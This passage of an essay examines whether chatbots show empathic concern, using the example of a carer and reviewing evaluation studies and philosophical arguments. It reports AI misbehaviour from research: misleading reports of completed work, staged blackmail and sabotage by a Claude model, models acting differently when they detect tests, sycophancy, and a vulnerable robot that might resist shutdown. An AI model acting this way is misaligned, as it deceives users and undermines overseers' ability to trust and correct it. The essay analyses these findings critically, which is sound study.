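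Other tests show the same strengths and weaknesses. In HEART, LLM judges agreed with human raters on 78.7% of comparisons, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another. Agreement fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, and when the judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic replies. Chi's judges did fairly well on endorsement, scoring 0.63 and 0.65 against the trained raters' average. The judges in the goal-displacement study scored only 0.49 against outside raters on how far comfort had displaced help, so Ariel and Laban recommend using them for screening and leaving important comparisons to people.

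Asking precise questions changes the scores considerably. When Chacón Sartori had the same judge answer five yes-or-no questions for each aspect instead of giving an overall score, the average fell from 8.49 to 7.14 and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5. A judge that has to decide whether the chatbot asked about immediate danger has less opportunity to reward a caring tone.

Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, thinks LLM judges can help make chatbots more accountable. But in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), he warns that models can over-validate people to avoid hard truths, and still need to learn from experts when to confront someone. If the judge and the chatbot share that weakness, more automated scores won't reveal it.

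### What clinicians noticed

Clinicians who work with a system for months can find faults that nobody thought to include in a rating scale. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed seven peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote prompts telling models to use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), then tested the models in 110 sessions about the counsellors' own problems. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions.

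The team identified 15 ethical risks in five groups. Models gave the same advice to people in different circumstances, dominated conversations or reinforced false beliefs, and showed bias. They also handled crises badly, sometimes by refusing to discuss a sensitive subject or failing to direct the user to suitable help. One model kept labelling different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT category. Any one of those replies might have looked competent, and the fault became obvious only when someone read several.

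The remaining group, deceptive empathy, includes phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand". These could easily raise a score for perceived empathy, but the clinicians counted them as a risk because they suggest a connection that doesn't exist. The counsellors also had the training to recognise and correct a bad suggestion, whereas an ordinary user might follow it.

This research is good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. It included no comparison group of human therapists, and the newest models tested were from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. In the simulated sessions, the clients' messages came from real conversations with human counsellors, so the clients couldn't react to what the model said. The method is also slow. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist who didn't work on the study, points out in Brown University's *New study* (2025) that a team of clinical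 experts needed more than a year to demonstrate these risks, while most AI evaluation uses automatic measures with no human involved.

### What a better evaluation would measure

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), written with funding from the AI company Inflection, sets out criteria for better tests. Experts would help design the tests, which would use conversations with several turns and include users' own judgements alongside other measures. An unsafe reply would mean automatic failure, however good the rest of the conversation was. These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern the conversation itself, and what happens afterwards matters more to the carer.

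A carer might give a chatbot's reply five stars and be no better off a month later, or resent a blunt question that eventually got her some help. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign several hundred carers to different chatbots, ask them to rate each conversation when it ends, and follow up after a week, a month and three months. They could ask how distressed the carers are, how they are sleeping, whether they have arranged respite care and how often they see other people. They should also check on the relatives the carers look after, who never rate the chatbot.

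Evaluations need to count both failures to refer someone in danger and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that sends every sad person to a crisis line may teach them to stop confiding in it. A correct referral would name a service that is open, takes people in the user's situation and operates where they live. The evaluation should also record whether the person reached the service.

Honest disagreement is harder to score, because a rater who sees only the carer's complaint can't tell whether she is right about her brother. Researchers could solve this by writing scenarios where they know the answer. In one version, the brother has been in hospital and was too embarrassed to say so. The simulated carer mentions an unexplained phone call from him if the chatbot asks about recent contact. In another version, he is avoiding the work. A good chatbot would acknowledge her anger in both, ask before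 judging, and reach different conclusions. Testing both versions would catch chatbots that always take her side or always defend her brother.

Even a large trial would probably include too few emergencies to compare how well chatbots handle them. So besides following up real users, researchers would also need to simulate crises, run each one many times and have clinicians check the results.

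## How could one tell whether a system acts out of concern?

A smoke alarm protects people without caring about them. Similarly, a chatbot in a large trial might help carers sleep better and arrange more respite care simply because its developers had found the replies that produce those results. To have empathic concern, it would have to treat the carer's welfare as a goal in its own right. Nobody can observe a motive directly, in a machine or a person, but different motives predict different behaviour when helping becomes inconvenient. Researchers can test those predictions without settling whether the system feels anything.

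### What concern should predict

A concerned system should respond to a carer's welfare, even when that loses her approval. Suppose she writes, "Mum wanders at night, so I've started locking her in her bedroom. Please tell me that's OK." Reassurance would please her, but her mother couldn't get out in a fire. A concerned system would say so and help her find something safer, such as a sensor that wakes her when the door opens. One reply like this proves little, because the system may have learned to contradict people about locked doors. Researchers would also need to test a message in which she asks for harshness, such as "Be brutal. I'm a terrible daughter, aren't I?" A concerned system should answer that message more kindly than she asked.

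The system should also help when helping requires a sacrifice. This is hard to test, because a chatbot doesn't lose sleep by answering at three in the morning. It has to sacrifice something it otherwise reliably pursues, such as a good rating, a finished task or obedience to the company running it. For example, an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, might have a limited number of steps to complete the carer's tax return. While going through her papers, it learns from a letter that her mother's care funding will stop on Friday unless she replies. If it uses its remaining steps to alert her and draft a reply, it gives up finishing the return in order to help her.

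If a system is acting out of concern for a carer, it should look for another way to help her when one fails, such as a day centre if the respite service is full. Persistence alone doesn't show concern, since an email program also keeps retrying a message that won't send. Switching between methods that have nothing in common except that each would get her a night's rest would be better evidence. The system should also stop looking for help when her brother agrees to come, even if that leaves it with nothing to do. A companion app that responded by listing reasons why he wouldn't cope would fail this test.

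A system that acts out of concern should also do so when nobody is watching. Suppose the agent promises to send the respite application overnight, and the carer gives it five stars and goes to bed. Researchers could ask the respite service whether a complete form ever arrived. This check matters because Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced reviewers the AI had accomplished something when it hadn't, and a tired carer would probably be easier to convince than a reviewer.

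### How Batson separated concern from self-interest

Batson had to rule out three self-interested explanations for helping: reducing one's own distress, avoiding punishment (including guilt) and gaining a reward (including pride) (Scanlan, 2024, *Empathy*). According to In-Mind, the experiments varied whether helping was the best way to end the other person's need or to get one of these benefits. The researchers then compared people with high and low concern.

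*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981) reports the experiment with Elaine, which tested for distress as a motive by varying how easily its 44 students could leave. Among those who could leave early, 91% of the students who saw Elaine as like themselves offered to take her shocks, compared with 18% of those who saw her as different. The contrast is striking, but each group had only about 11 students, so the percentages represent roughly ten people and two.

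Researchers tested whether people help out of fear of disapproval by making the choice secret. In a 1986 study led by Jim Fultz, students read notes from a lonely woman, and some understood that nobody would find out whether they had offered to spend time with her. Students with high concern still offered more time than those with low concern. Batson's team tested whether people help for the satisfaction of helping. In a 1988 study, the team told some participants that the other person no longer faced shocks and no longer needed their help. Participants with high concern felt about as good as when they had ended the shocks themselves, though someone who wanted the satisfaction of helping should have been disappointed.

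These designs rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another, that people help when they see part of themselves in the other person, which would make the help less selfless than it looks.

The basic logic works for machines, and in one respect it works better. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change a single detail, whereas each student could meet Elaine only once. But the details need adapting:

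- **Escape.** It is unclear whether a model has any distress to get away from. Researchers could instead give it an easy way to end the conversation respectably, such as a helpline number, and see whether it still does so after the carer has said that the helpline is closed.
- **Reward.** A chatbot normally gets no reward for an individual reply once its training is over. The main rival to concern is therefore a habit of writing whatever raters liked during training. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which raters would probably have preferred the wrong reply.
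- **Cost.** Batson and Shaw point out that someone who dies saving others may have misjudged the danger. In the same way, an agent that runs out of steps while helping the carer has made a sacrifice only if it had taken the limit into account.
- **Raising concern.** Batson could increase students' concern for Elaine and then ask them how they felt. Nobody has an equally well-understood way to do this with a model, and strengthening Claude's "loving" emotion vector made it more sycophantic.

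It is also hard to test how a model behaves when it is unobserved. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that newer models are better at noticing fake data and obstacles that look designed to test them. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so such tests remain useful for comparing models, even if they are inaccurate about how often each one misbehaves.

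### Asking the model, or giving it a choice

Some researchers have given models the questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models, all now old, with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks how often a person has feelings such as an urge to help someone who is upset. GPT-4o scored 14 out of 64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.5, while psychology students in earlier research averaged about 44. On a test of understanding other people's emotions, GPT-4o scored 80% and students scored 71%. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models are strong on cognitive empathy and weak on affective empathy.

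The low questionnaire scores are poor evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Post-training often teaches models to deny having feelings, and a developer could raise the score by telling a model to describe itself as tender-hearted. Five models' scores of 0 are also odd, because half of the 16 questions are worded so that "never" is the empathic answer, and a model that answered "never" throughout should have scored 32. Those models probably declined to answer, or the scoring went wrong. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-reports are a disputed measure of affective empathy even in people.

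Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tried to compare words with behaviour. In his study, 24 models rated their agreement with 15 statements, such as one about encouraging users to do small favours for others. The average rating was 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which he converted to a percentage:

(5.65 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) = 77.5%

The models then responded to 17 dilemmas, three times each, and picked the option that favoured other people 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference of about 12 points a "virtue signaling gap".

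The behaviour in question was typing A or B. The prompt told the model it was advising a friend who had to choose, for example, between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping a neighbour move. The friend and neighbour were fictional, and the model gave up nothing whichever letter it picked. Andric acknowledges that this framing measures what a model recommends to others rather than what it would choose for itself.

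The task may even count concern as selfishness. In one dilemma, a stranger is drowning, and the friend can wait for help or swim out. A model that cared about the friend might well advise waiting, since untrained rescuers can drown too. If the carer asked whether to rest on Saturday or sit with her mother again, a system that always picked the other-focused option would get a perfect score but always tell her to sit with her mother. In a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model chose it every time. Andric removed that option to make the models choose between the other two, but it may often have been the best advice.

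The gap is hard to interpret. Fairly strong agreement with a statement about generosity doesn't predict that a model will choose the generous option in 77.5% of dilemmas, so subtracting one percentage from the other has no clear meaning. The study does show that models differ widely when forced to choose, with generous choices ranging from 48% to 85%, and that a model's description of itself is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

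### People's words are weak evidence too

People's caring words, like machines', are a poor guide to how empathic they are. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort an AI playing someone who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Each person had three short conversations, and an LLM judge scored how well they encouraged the other to say more, validated feelings and showed understanding. They lost points if they dismissed feelings, gave unrequested advice or talked about themselves.

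People's self-rated empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in these scores. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but struggle to express it.

Short feedback from an AI coach then raised the scores by about one standard deviation. The coaching taught people what to say and didn't try to change what they felt, so their improvement doesn't necessarily mean that they felt more concern.

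The participants knew that nobody was really suffering, and the study relied on their own accounts of how empathic they were. Some of the advice that lost them points may also have come from real concern. So the results don't show that concern makes no difference to how people treat a friend in trouble. They do suggest that the carer shouldn't judge her sister by one clumsy text. If her sister has driven over at midnight several times, that is much better evidence of concern. Similar behaviour from a machine would also be better evidence than kind wording.

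### Does trained care carry over to new situations?

If a system treats people's welfare as a goal, it should help in situations that its training didn't cover. A chatbot trained on thousands of conversations with carers might learn to ask reliably about respite care. It might still do nothing useful for an exhausted teacher, or for a carer who asks for help with a spreadsheet and mentions in passing that she hasn't slept for three days.

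The best evidence comes from research into a different kind of misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put an older Claude model into staged situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

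The team got the same improvement with far less material by training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself faced the temptation. The model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test had mostly improved the test score. This suggests training a support chatbot on the reasons for putting someone's welfare first as well as on examples of kind replies. The evidence is only indirect, because refraining from blackmail is very different from finding someone a sitter.

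The older Claude model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in a staged scenario had a name other than Claude. This should worry people who use companion apps, which routinely give a model a new name and personality, because the model may then lose some of its trained good behaviour.

Other results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked in longer conversations and on a benchmark not used to develop them. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference to its results in realistic tests. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies Claude's inner workings,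 writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment carries weight because Anthropic reported some of the most encouraging results. Trained care can carry over to new situations, but it needs to be tested in them.

Identical training can also leave models with different values. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences. Before this training, one copy was given documents that explained the preferences through pro-American values, and the other was given documents that explained them through affordability. The first copy went on to favour pro-American policy positions,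 while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

Suppose two chatbots learn from identical caring replies, but one has first read that such replies help people and the other that they keep customers loyal. Both might give the same answer to a carer who writes "I can't do this any more". They might behave differently only when she tries to cancel her subscription, so researchers need to test systems in situations where helping the person conflicts with keeping the customer.

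An easier check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes Anthropic's analysis of 309,815 conversations, in which Claude's tone varied with the language. The difference in tone may be harmless, since conventions of politeness differ, but a carer who writes about the locked bedroom should get the same warning about fire in both languages.

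A model's written reasoning can give clues about why it helped, but Lindsey reports growing concern that capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A model could also write that it wants the best for the carer only because such sentences are common in its training data.

Existing tests can show that a model corrects a user who wants agreement, or that its good behaviour continues in some new settings. None of the studies described here combined a person to help, a need to give something up to help them, a block on the obvious way of helping, and a check of the result when the model had no sign of being watched. Doing well on many unfamiliar versions of such a test would be good evidence that a system's behaviour is organised around people's welfare. A failure would be harder to interpret. The students in Batson's research also helped less when the shocks were clearly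 painful, and a model may fail because it misunderstood the situation or lacked the right tool.

### Whose motive is it?

When a chatbot comforts the carer, at least three motives could be involved. The developer that trained the model has its reasons, the company that put it into an app has others, and the model may or may not have anything that counts as a motive.

A developer's intentions, whether good or selfish, don't settle what its model is like. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It is evidence of what the company says it wants, but the training might not have worked. A developer might also train a model to care about users only because caring products sell, and still end up with a model whose behaviour is guided by their welfare. Human parents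 probably evolved to love their children because it helped their genes survive, but what they want is for their children to be all right.

The company running the app can change how the model behaves without retraining it, by writing instructions that the user usually can't see. These might tell the model to help people with whatever they came for, or to keep them subscribed.

Researchers could separate these influences with a design much like Batson's. They would test two models under each set of instructions, having a simulated carer say she wants to cancel because the app keeps her up at night.

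| What happens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models help her leave under the helpful instructions and obstruct her under the others | The company's instructions decide the outcome |
| One model helps her leave under both sets of instructions, and the other doesn't | The models differ, probably because of how their developers trained them |
| Both models obstruct her under both sets of instructions | Training has made them hold on to users, or they have misunderstood what she wants |

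A model that always helps her cancel might be following a narrow rule about cancellations. To check, researchers would repeat the comparison with conflicts that no rule is likely to cover, such as an instruction to recommend the company's paid sitting service when a free one is available that night. Outsiders can run this test on a real app only if the company reveals the model's instructions or lets them substitute their own.

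## Does it matter if the system feels nothing?

A chatbot might do well on every test of concern and still feel nothing. It might help the carer cancel her subscription, warn her about the locked bedroom, and keep trying until it found someone to sit with her mother. Some philosophers and psychologists think the lack of feeling makes artificial empathy hollow or even harmful. Others think it matters little as long as the carer is better off.

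They are often answering different questions: whether the system feels anything, whether it acts for the carer's sake, and whether it misleads her. These invented cases, some of them about people, show how the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

| Who answers the carer | Feels something? | Acts for her sake? | Misleads her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sister who finds the message so upsetting that she puts her phone away | Yes | No | No |
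| A nurse, numb after a double shift, who rings round until she finds a sitter | No | Yes | No |
| A call-centre agent who pities her but talks her out of cancelling to meet a target | Yes | No | Yes, about whose interests the call serves |
| A companion app that writes "My heart aches for you" to keep her subscribed | Probably not | No | Yes, if she believes it |
| A clearly labelled chatbot that lists respite services and claims no feelings | Probably not | Unclear | No |
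| An imaginary chatbot that has feelings but learned in training to deny them | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in the opposite direction |

Given the choice, the carer would probably do best to call the nurse.

### Attention without feeling

Whether a machine that feels nothing can be empathetic depends on the definition. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn requires an empathiser to feel what the other person's emotion is like, which rules out such a machine. But *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a research review, points out that health care usually requires only understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do. Both definitions are reasonable, but neither shows whether a patient loses anything when the machine feels nothing.

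Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". Parts of their paper suggest that the obstacle is a lack of feeling, since they trace empathy to biological emotions that resonate with another person's. When they answer objections, however, they say that the person giving empathy doesn't need any particular conscious experience, but does need to follow the patient's emotional shifts closely and want to help. They add that even a conscious machine would fall short if it didn't want to help.

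They give three reasons why this attention matters in medicine. First, patients often hint at a worry before they reveal it, for instance by saying very anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and they say more once they sense that the doctor understands how important it is. Second, patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, but they are more likely to follow the advice of a doctor they trust, which often means one who seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Third, cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised during the diagnosis coped better and sought treatment more actively.

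This is good evidence that perceiving empathy helps patients, but it doesn't show that the empathy has to be real. A machine might produce some of the same benefits. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues) cites research in which people often disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worried less about being judged. Patients may find a machine harder to trust, especially if they know that nobody is worried about them.

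Montemayor's team also argue that a system with no intention to help can only get things right by accident. That seems too strong, since a model whose training lets it reliably pick up the anxiety in the headache remark isn't merely lucky. A narrower and more convincing argument is that a system trained to please people will attend to their needs only when doing so pleases them. It may comfort the carer well and still approve of the locked bedroom. But this argument is about motivation, which behavioural tests can examine, and different training might produce a different result.

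Misselhorn and Montemayor's team both compare systems that feel nothing to psychopaths, but the comparison has a similar weakness. A person who understands others but feels no remorse is dangerous partly because of what they want. A machine may have no such wants, although the company running it may want the carer's money.

### Does empathy have to cost something?

Perry (2023) argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* that people value empathy partly for the effort it takes. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), including Perry, add in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* that people often avoid empathising when they can and save much of their empathy for those close to them, so receiving it is also a sign of closeness.

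But the effort someone makes seems to matter mainly as evidence that they care. A sister who walks over from next door could care just as much as one who drives across the city.

A newer version of the argument avoids this problem. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well when it becomes effortless or automated. Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy builds relationships people can turn to when they need help later. This would explain why a clumsy text from her sister could mean more to the carer than a polished one from a chatbot. It also suggests that machine sympathy could gain value even if it took no effort. If a chatbot said it was worried only when it was about to arrange help, and then always did so, the carer could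 learn from those words that help was coming.

Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doesn't think it is genuine. They are right, but the same point counts against defending chatbots on the grounds that people perceive them as empathetic, because the carer can mistakenly believe that a chatbot cares.

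They also imagine a personalised system that treats one user as more important than anyone else, and they expect its users to see its concern as genuine. They might, but a developer could create that impression by having the system tell every user that they are special. Only a real sacrifice would show that the carer came first.

How much someone needs a human also depends on what they are looking for. Rubin and Arnon's team describe people as coming to therapy for practical tools and human connection, in different proportions. A carer who wants exercises to help her sleep may lose little by using a chatbot, but one who wants somebody to care whether she sleeps may lose a great deal. The team warn that people can misjudge which they need, and cite research in which the main reason for calling crisis helplines was to have someone to talk to.

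### Thin and thick empathy

The psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. In a discussion of her work, the newsletter Cognitive Resonance describes AI's imitation of empathy as thin. Thick empathy comes from a person who can act on someone's behalf. A carer might get thin empathy from a chatbot that tells her she deserves a rest, and thick empathy from a friend who looks after her mother for the weekend.

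One reader in that discussion replies that most people need only "sufficient" empathy, which many humans fail to provide, and compares it to meditation, which is useful even to someone who never reaches Nirvana. The newsletter's writer answers that the most vulnerable people may settle for sufficient empathy when they need the thick kind. Both could be right about different people. A thin reply may help a carer when nobody else is awake, but she is worse off if even a good reply stops her ringing a friend who would have come round.

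As the newsletter describes it, the distinction also combines being human with being able to act. A friend on another continent may only be able to offer words, while an AI agent with access to a booking system might find a sitter. That would be some of the practical help that makes thick empathy valuable.

It would still lack answerability, which *Why care resists coding* emphasises. If a nurse promises a sitter who never arrives, the carer can ask the nurse to explain, and the nurse has to face her. If a chatbot makes the same promise, the company can refund her or pay damages, but the chatbot can't take responsibility as the nurse can. The paper therefore objects mainly to AI that replaces care between people, and accepts AI that helps clinicians who remain responsible for the result.

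### The case for comfort without feeling

*In praise of empathic AI* has four authors who had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing in people. They deliberately leave open whether AI can be empathic and ask whether its expressions of empathy help the people who receive them. People can become absorbed in a television character they know is fictional, so the authors think people might also feel cared for by a chatbot they know is a machine.

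They also point to the failings of human empathy. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and feel it more readily for members of their own group. They may treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. When the authors gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these tendencies.

The point about tiredness is persuasive, since a chatbot will answer the carer's tenth message as patiently as her first. The point about bias is weaker, because it rests on the paper's own informal tests of one early chatbot. Later research found that Claude's tone varied with the user's language. A chatbot could also sound equally kind to everyone and still understand some people less well.

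There may also be better ways to help tired humans. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames working conditions and recommends less paperwork and longer consultations. This is sensible advice for a health service, but it doesn't help a carer who needs an answer immediately.

Inzlicht and colleagues themselves acknowledge serious risks. People who get used to tireless sympathy may come to resent the limited sympathy that friends can offer, and may leave it to machines to comfort others. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* goes further and predicts that people will seek less empathy from each other and give less. This is a forecast, but asking only whether each user felt better could miss such a harm, because the carer might be happy with her chatbot while her friends got out of the habit of asking how she was.

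### A placebo that talks

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that works through the patient's expectations. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify using it. The usual ethical objection to placebos explains why. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as a painkiller may relieve real pain, but does so by deceiving the patient. The patient hasn't agreed to this and may stop trusting the doctor after finding out.

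By this reasoning, a company can't defend a chatbot that pretends to care just by showing that its users feel better. Inzlicht and colleagues are much more enthusiastic about the technology, but they also object to concealment, calling it "dishonest and manipulative" to use empathic AI without telling people.

A chatbot that is open about what it is might still comfort people, just as a placebo may help people who know they are taking one. In a 2010 trial led by Ted Kaptchuk, people with irritable bowel syndrome who knowingly took placebo pills reported more relief than people who got no pills. The patients had also heard that placebos can have powerful effects, so their expectations may have been high.

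The comparison with a placebo fits some sentences better than others. "You sound ashamed of losing your temper" can help the carer understand herself, whoever or whatever wrote it. "Respite care could give you a night off" is useful if it is true. Only "My heart aches for you" depends on her believing that the writer feels something. This matches the experiments in which labelling a reply as AI-written weakened expressions of shared feeling and concern more than expressions of understanding. A developer could therefore remove the misleading sentences and keep most of the help.

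Telling users that they are talking to an AI may not be enough if the chatbot then writes as though it worries about them. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used the language of shared feeling while also stating that it couldn't share feelings as humans do, and they wondered how much such disclaimers matter. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), warns that designed empathy lulls people into thinking that a chatbot understands them. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, argues that people project an inner life onto systems that imitate one. He is confident that these systems have no inner life, but nobody has established that. An honest chatbot would claim neither to have feelings nor to know for certain that it has none.

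Disclosure works least well for people who can't understand or remember it. The carer's mother might believe that a robotic seal is alive, even if staff keep explaining that it isn't. Montemayor and colleagues think that such deception fails to respect the person, and prefer supervised visits from real pets or technology that connects people with one another. In the Australian trial of Paro, most of the seal's modest benefit remained when researchers switched off its robotic features, so a soft toy that nobody presents as alive might do nearly as much good.

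*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) addresses what people lose when they later learn that the system feels nothing. Several critics wrote the letter together, including Perry and all three members of Montemayor's team.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick helps to explain the loss. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they had. If the carer had spent a year believing that someone was glad to hear from her, the discovery could spoil her memory of those conversations as well as her comfort in future ones. She would still have whatever was real, such as a respite place the chatbot had helped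 her find. Knowing from the start what she was talking to would have spared her the discovery.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Some researchers want to build machines to which harm matters. An article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, explains their concern by comparing AI to sociopaths, who feel little or nothing at other people's pain. AI feels nothing at all, and it has no pain or fear of death of its own to restrain it. Developers usually respond by training models to predict emotions and act appropriately, which improves perspective taking and expressed empathy but doesn't give the machine any stake in the outcome.

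Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) proposed making machines vulnerable. A robot would have to keep itself intact, much as an animal has to stay fed and uninjured. It would then learn to treat signs of harm in others as it treats harm to itself. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist in the group, had already described how to build robots with a sense of their own vulnerability.

The attraction is that such a robot might recognise harms that nobody had listed for it, because it would have learned from its own case what damage is. But vulnerability alone wouldn't make it care. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that a robot tries to keep this total as low as possible:

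total harm = harm to itself + *w* × harm to the other person,

where *w* is how much the other person's harm counts. The carer's mother is falling. If the robot catches her, it suffers 3 units of damage and she suffers none. If it doesn't, it is unharmed and she suffers 10.

| Weight on her harm (*w*) | Total if it catches her | Total if it doesn't | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Lets her fall |
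| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | Lets her fall |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | Catches her |

A robot with no concern for its own safety would catch her whenever *w* was above zero. In this case vulnerability makes a robot less likely to help, and all the concern comes from *w*. Supporters would need to show that having something to lose helps a machine learn a high value of *w*, or at least understand better what hurts people.

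Human experience gives mixed support. People who have suffered are sometimes kinder for it, but cruel people are all vulnerable too, and the USC article notes that human sociopaths fear consequences for themselves. Sharing someone's distress can also make people want to get away from it, as many students did in the experiment with Elaine when they felt little concern for her. Similarly, a care robot that found the mother's crying painful might learn to leave the room.

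A machine with a strong drive to protect itself might also resist being switched off or repaired, which would be dangerous in a machine meant to be safer. Designers could make an exception so that it doesn't try to avoid being switched off, but they would have to make sure the exception held in situations they hadn't foreseen.

Making robots vulnerable also raises a moral objection. If the vulnerability is only a number that the robot tries to keep low, it is unclear why this should restrain the robot better than any other penalty. But if it involves real suffering, developers would be creating beings that can suffer so that they will treat people well, and the carer might then have to worry about the robot too.

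## What happens to people who come to rely on it, and what protects them?

A carer who types to a chatbot one night may still be doing it a year later. By then, the habit's effect on the rest of her life may matter more to her than whether the chatbot feels anything. She might see less of her sister, become more certain of a false belief because the chatbot agreed with it, tell a company things she has told nobody else, or get out of practice at managing a bad evening alone. Researchers have studied loneliness in thousands of people, but most of the evidence on delusions and suicide comes from companies' own figures and from lawsuits.

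### Relief tonight, loneliness later

In Harvard Gazette's *'Harvard Thinking': When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas says that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, and that the loneliest benefited most. Over a week, each conversation brought relief, but it didn't last until the next day. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks this looks like an addictive product, because someone who wakes up lonely again has good reason to go back.

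The relief that companion chatbots can bring is worth having. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes South Korean students whose loneliness fell by 15% and social anxiety by 18% over four weeks of regular chatbot use. Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much similar students changed without a chatbot.

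The worry is that people who get quick relief from a chatbot will spend less time with other people. A chatbot is always available, while a friend may be busy or want to talk about her own week. Some apps also show pleading messages when users try to leave. Researchers have to follow people for longer than an evening to see whether they withdraw from others.

OpenAI and MIT ran the best-known experiment, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays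 or the season could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This finding drew most of the attention, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to it more. The first version of the study also reported some benefits of voice modes over text, but the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the conditions that the researchers had assigned. Serious dependence was rare. After a week of use, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

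Guingrich and Graziano included the comparison group that the OpenAI study lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they had 183 people either use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. But ten minutes a day for three weeks is light use, and 183 people could easily be too few to detect a small effect.

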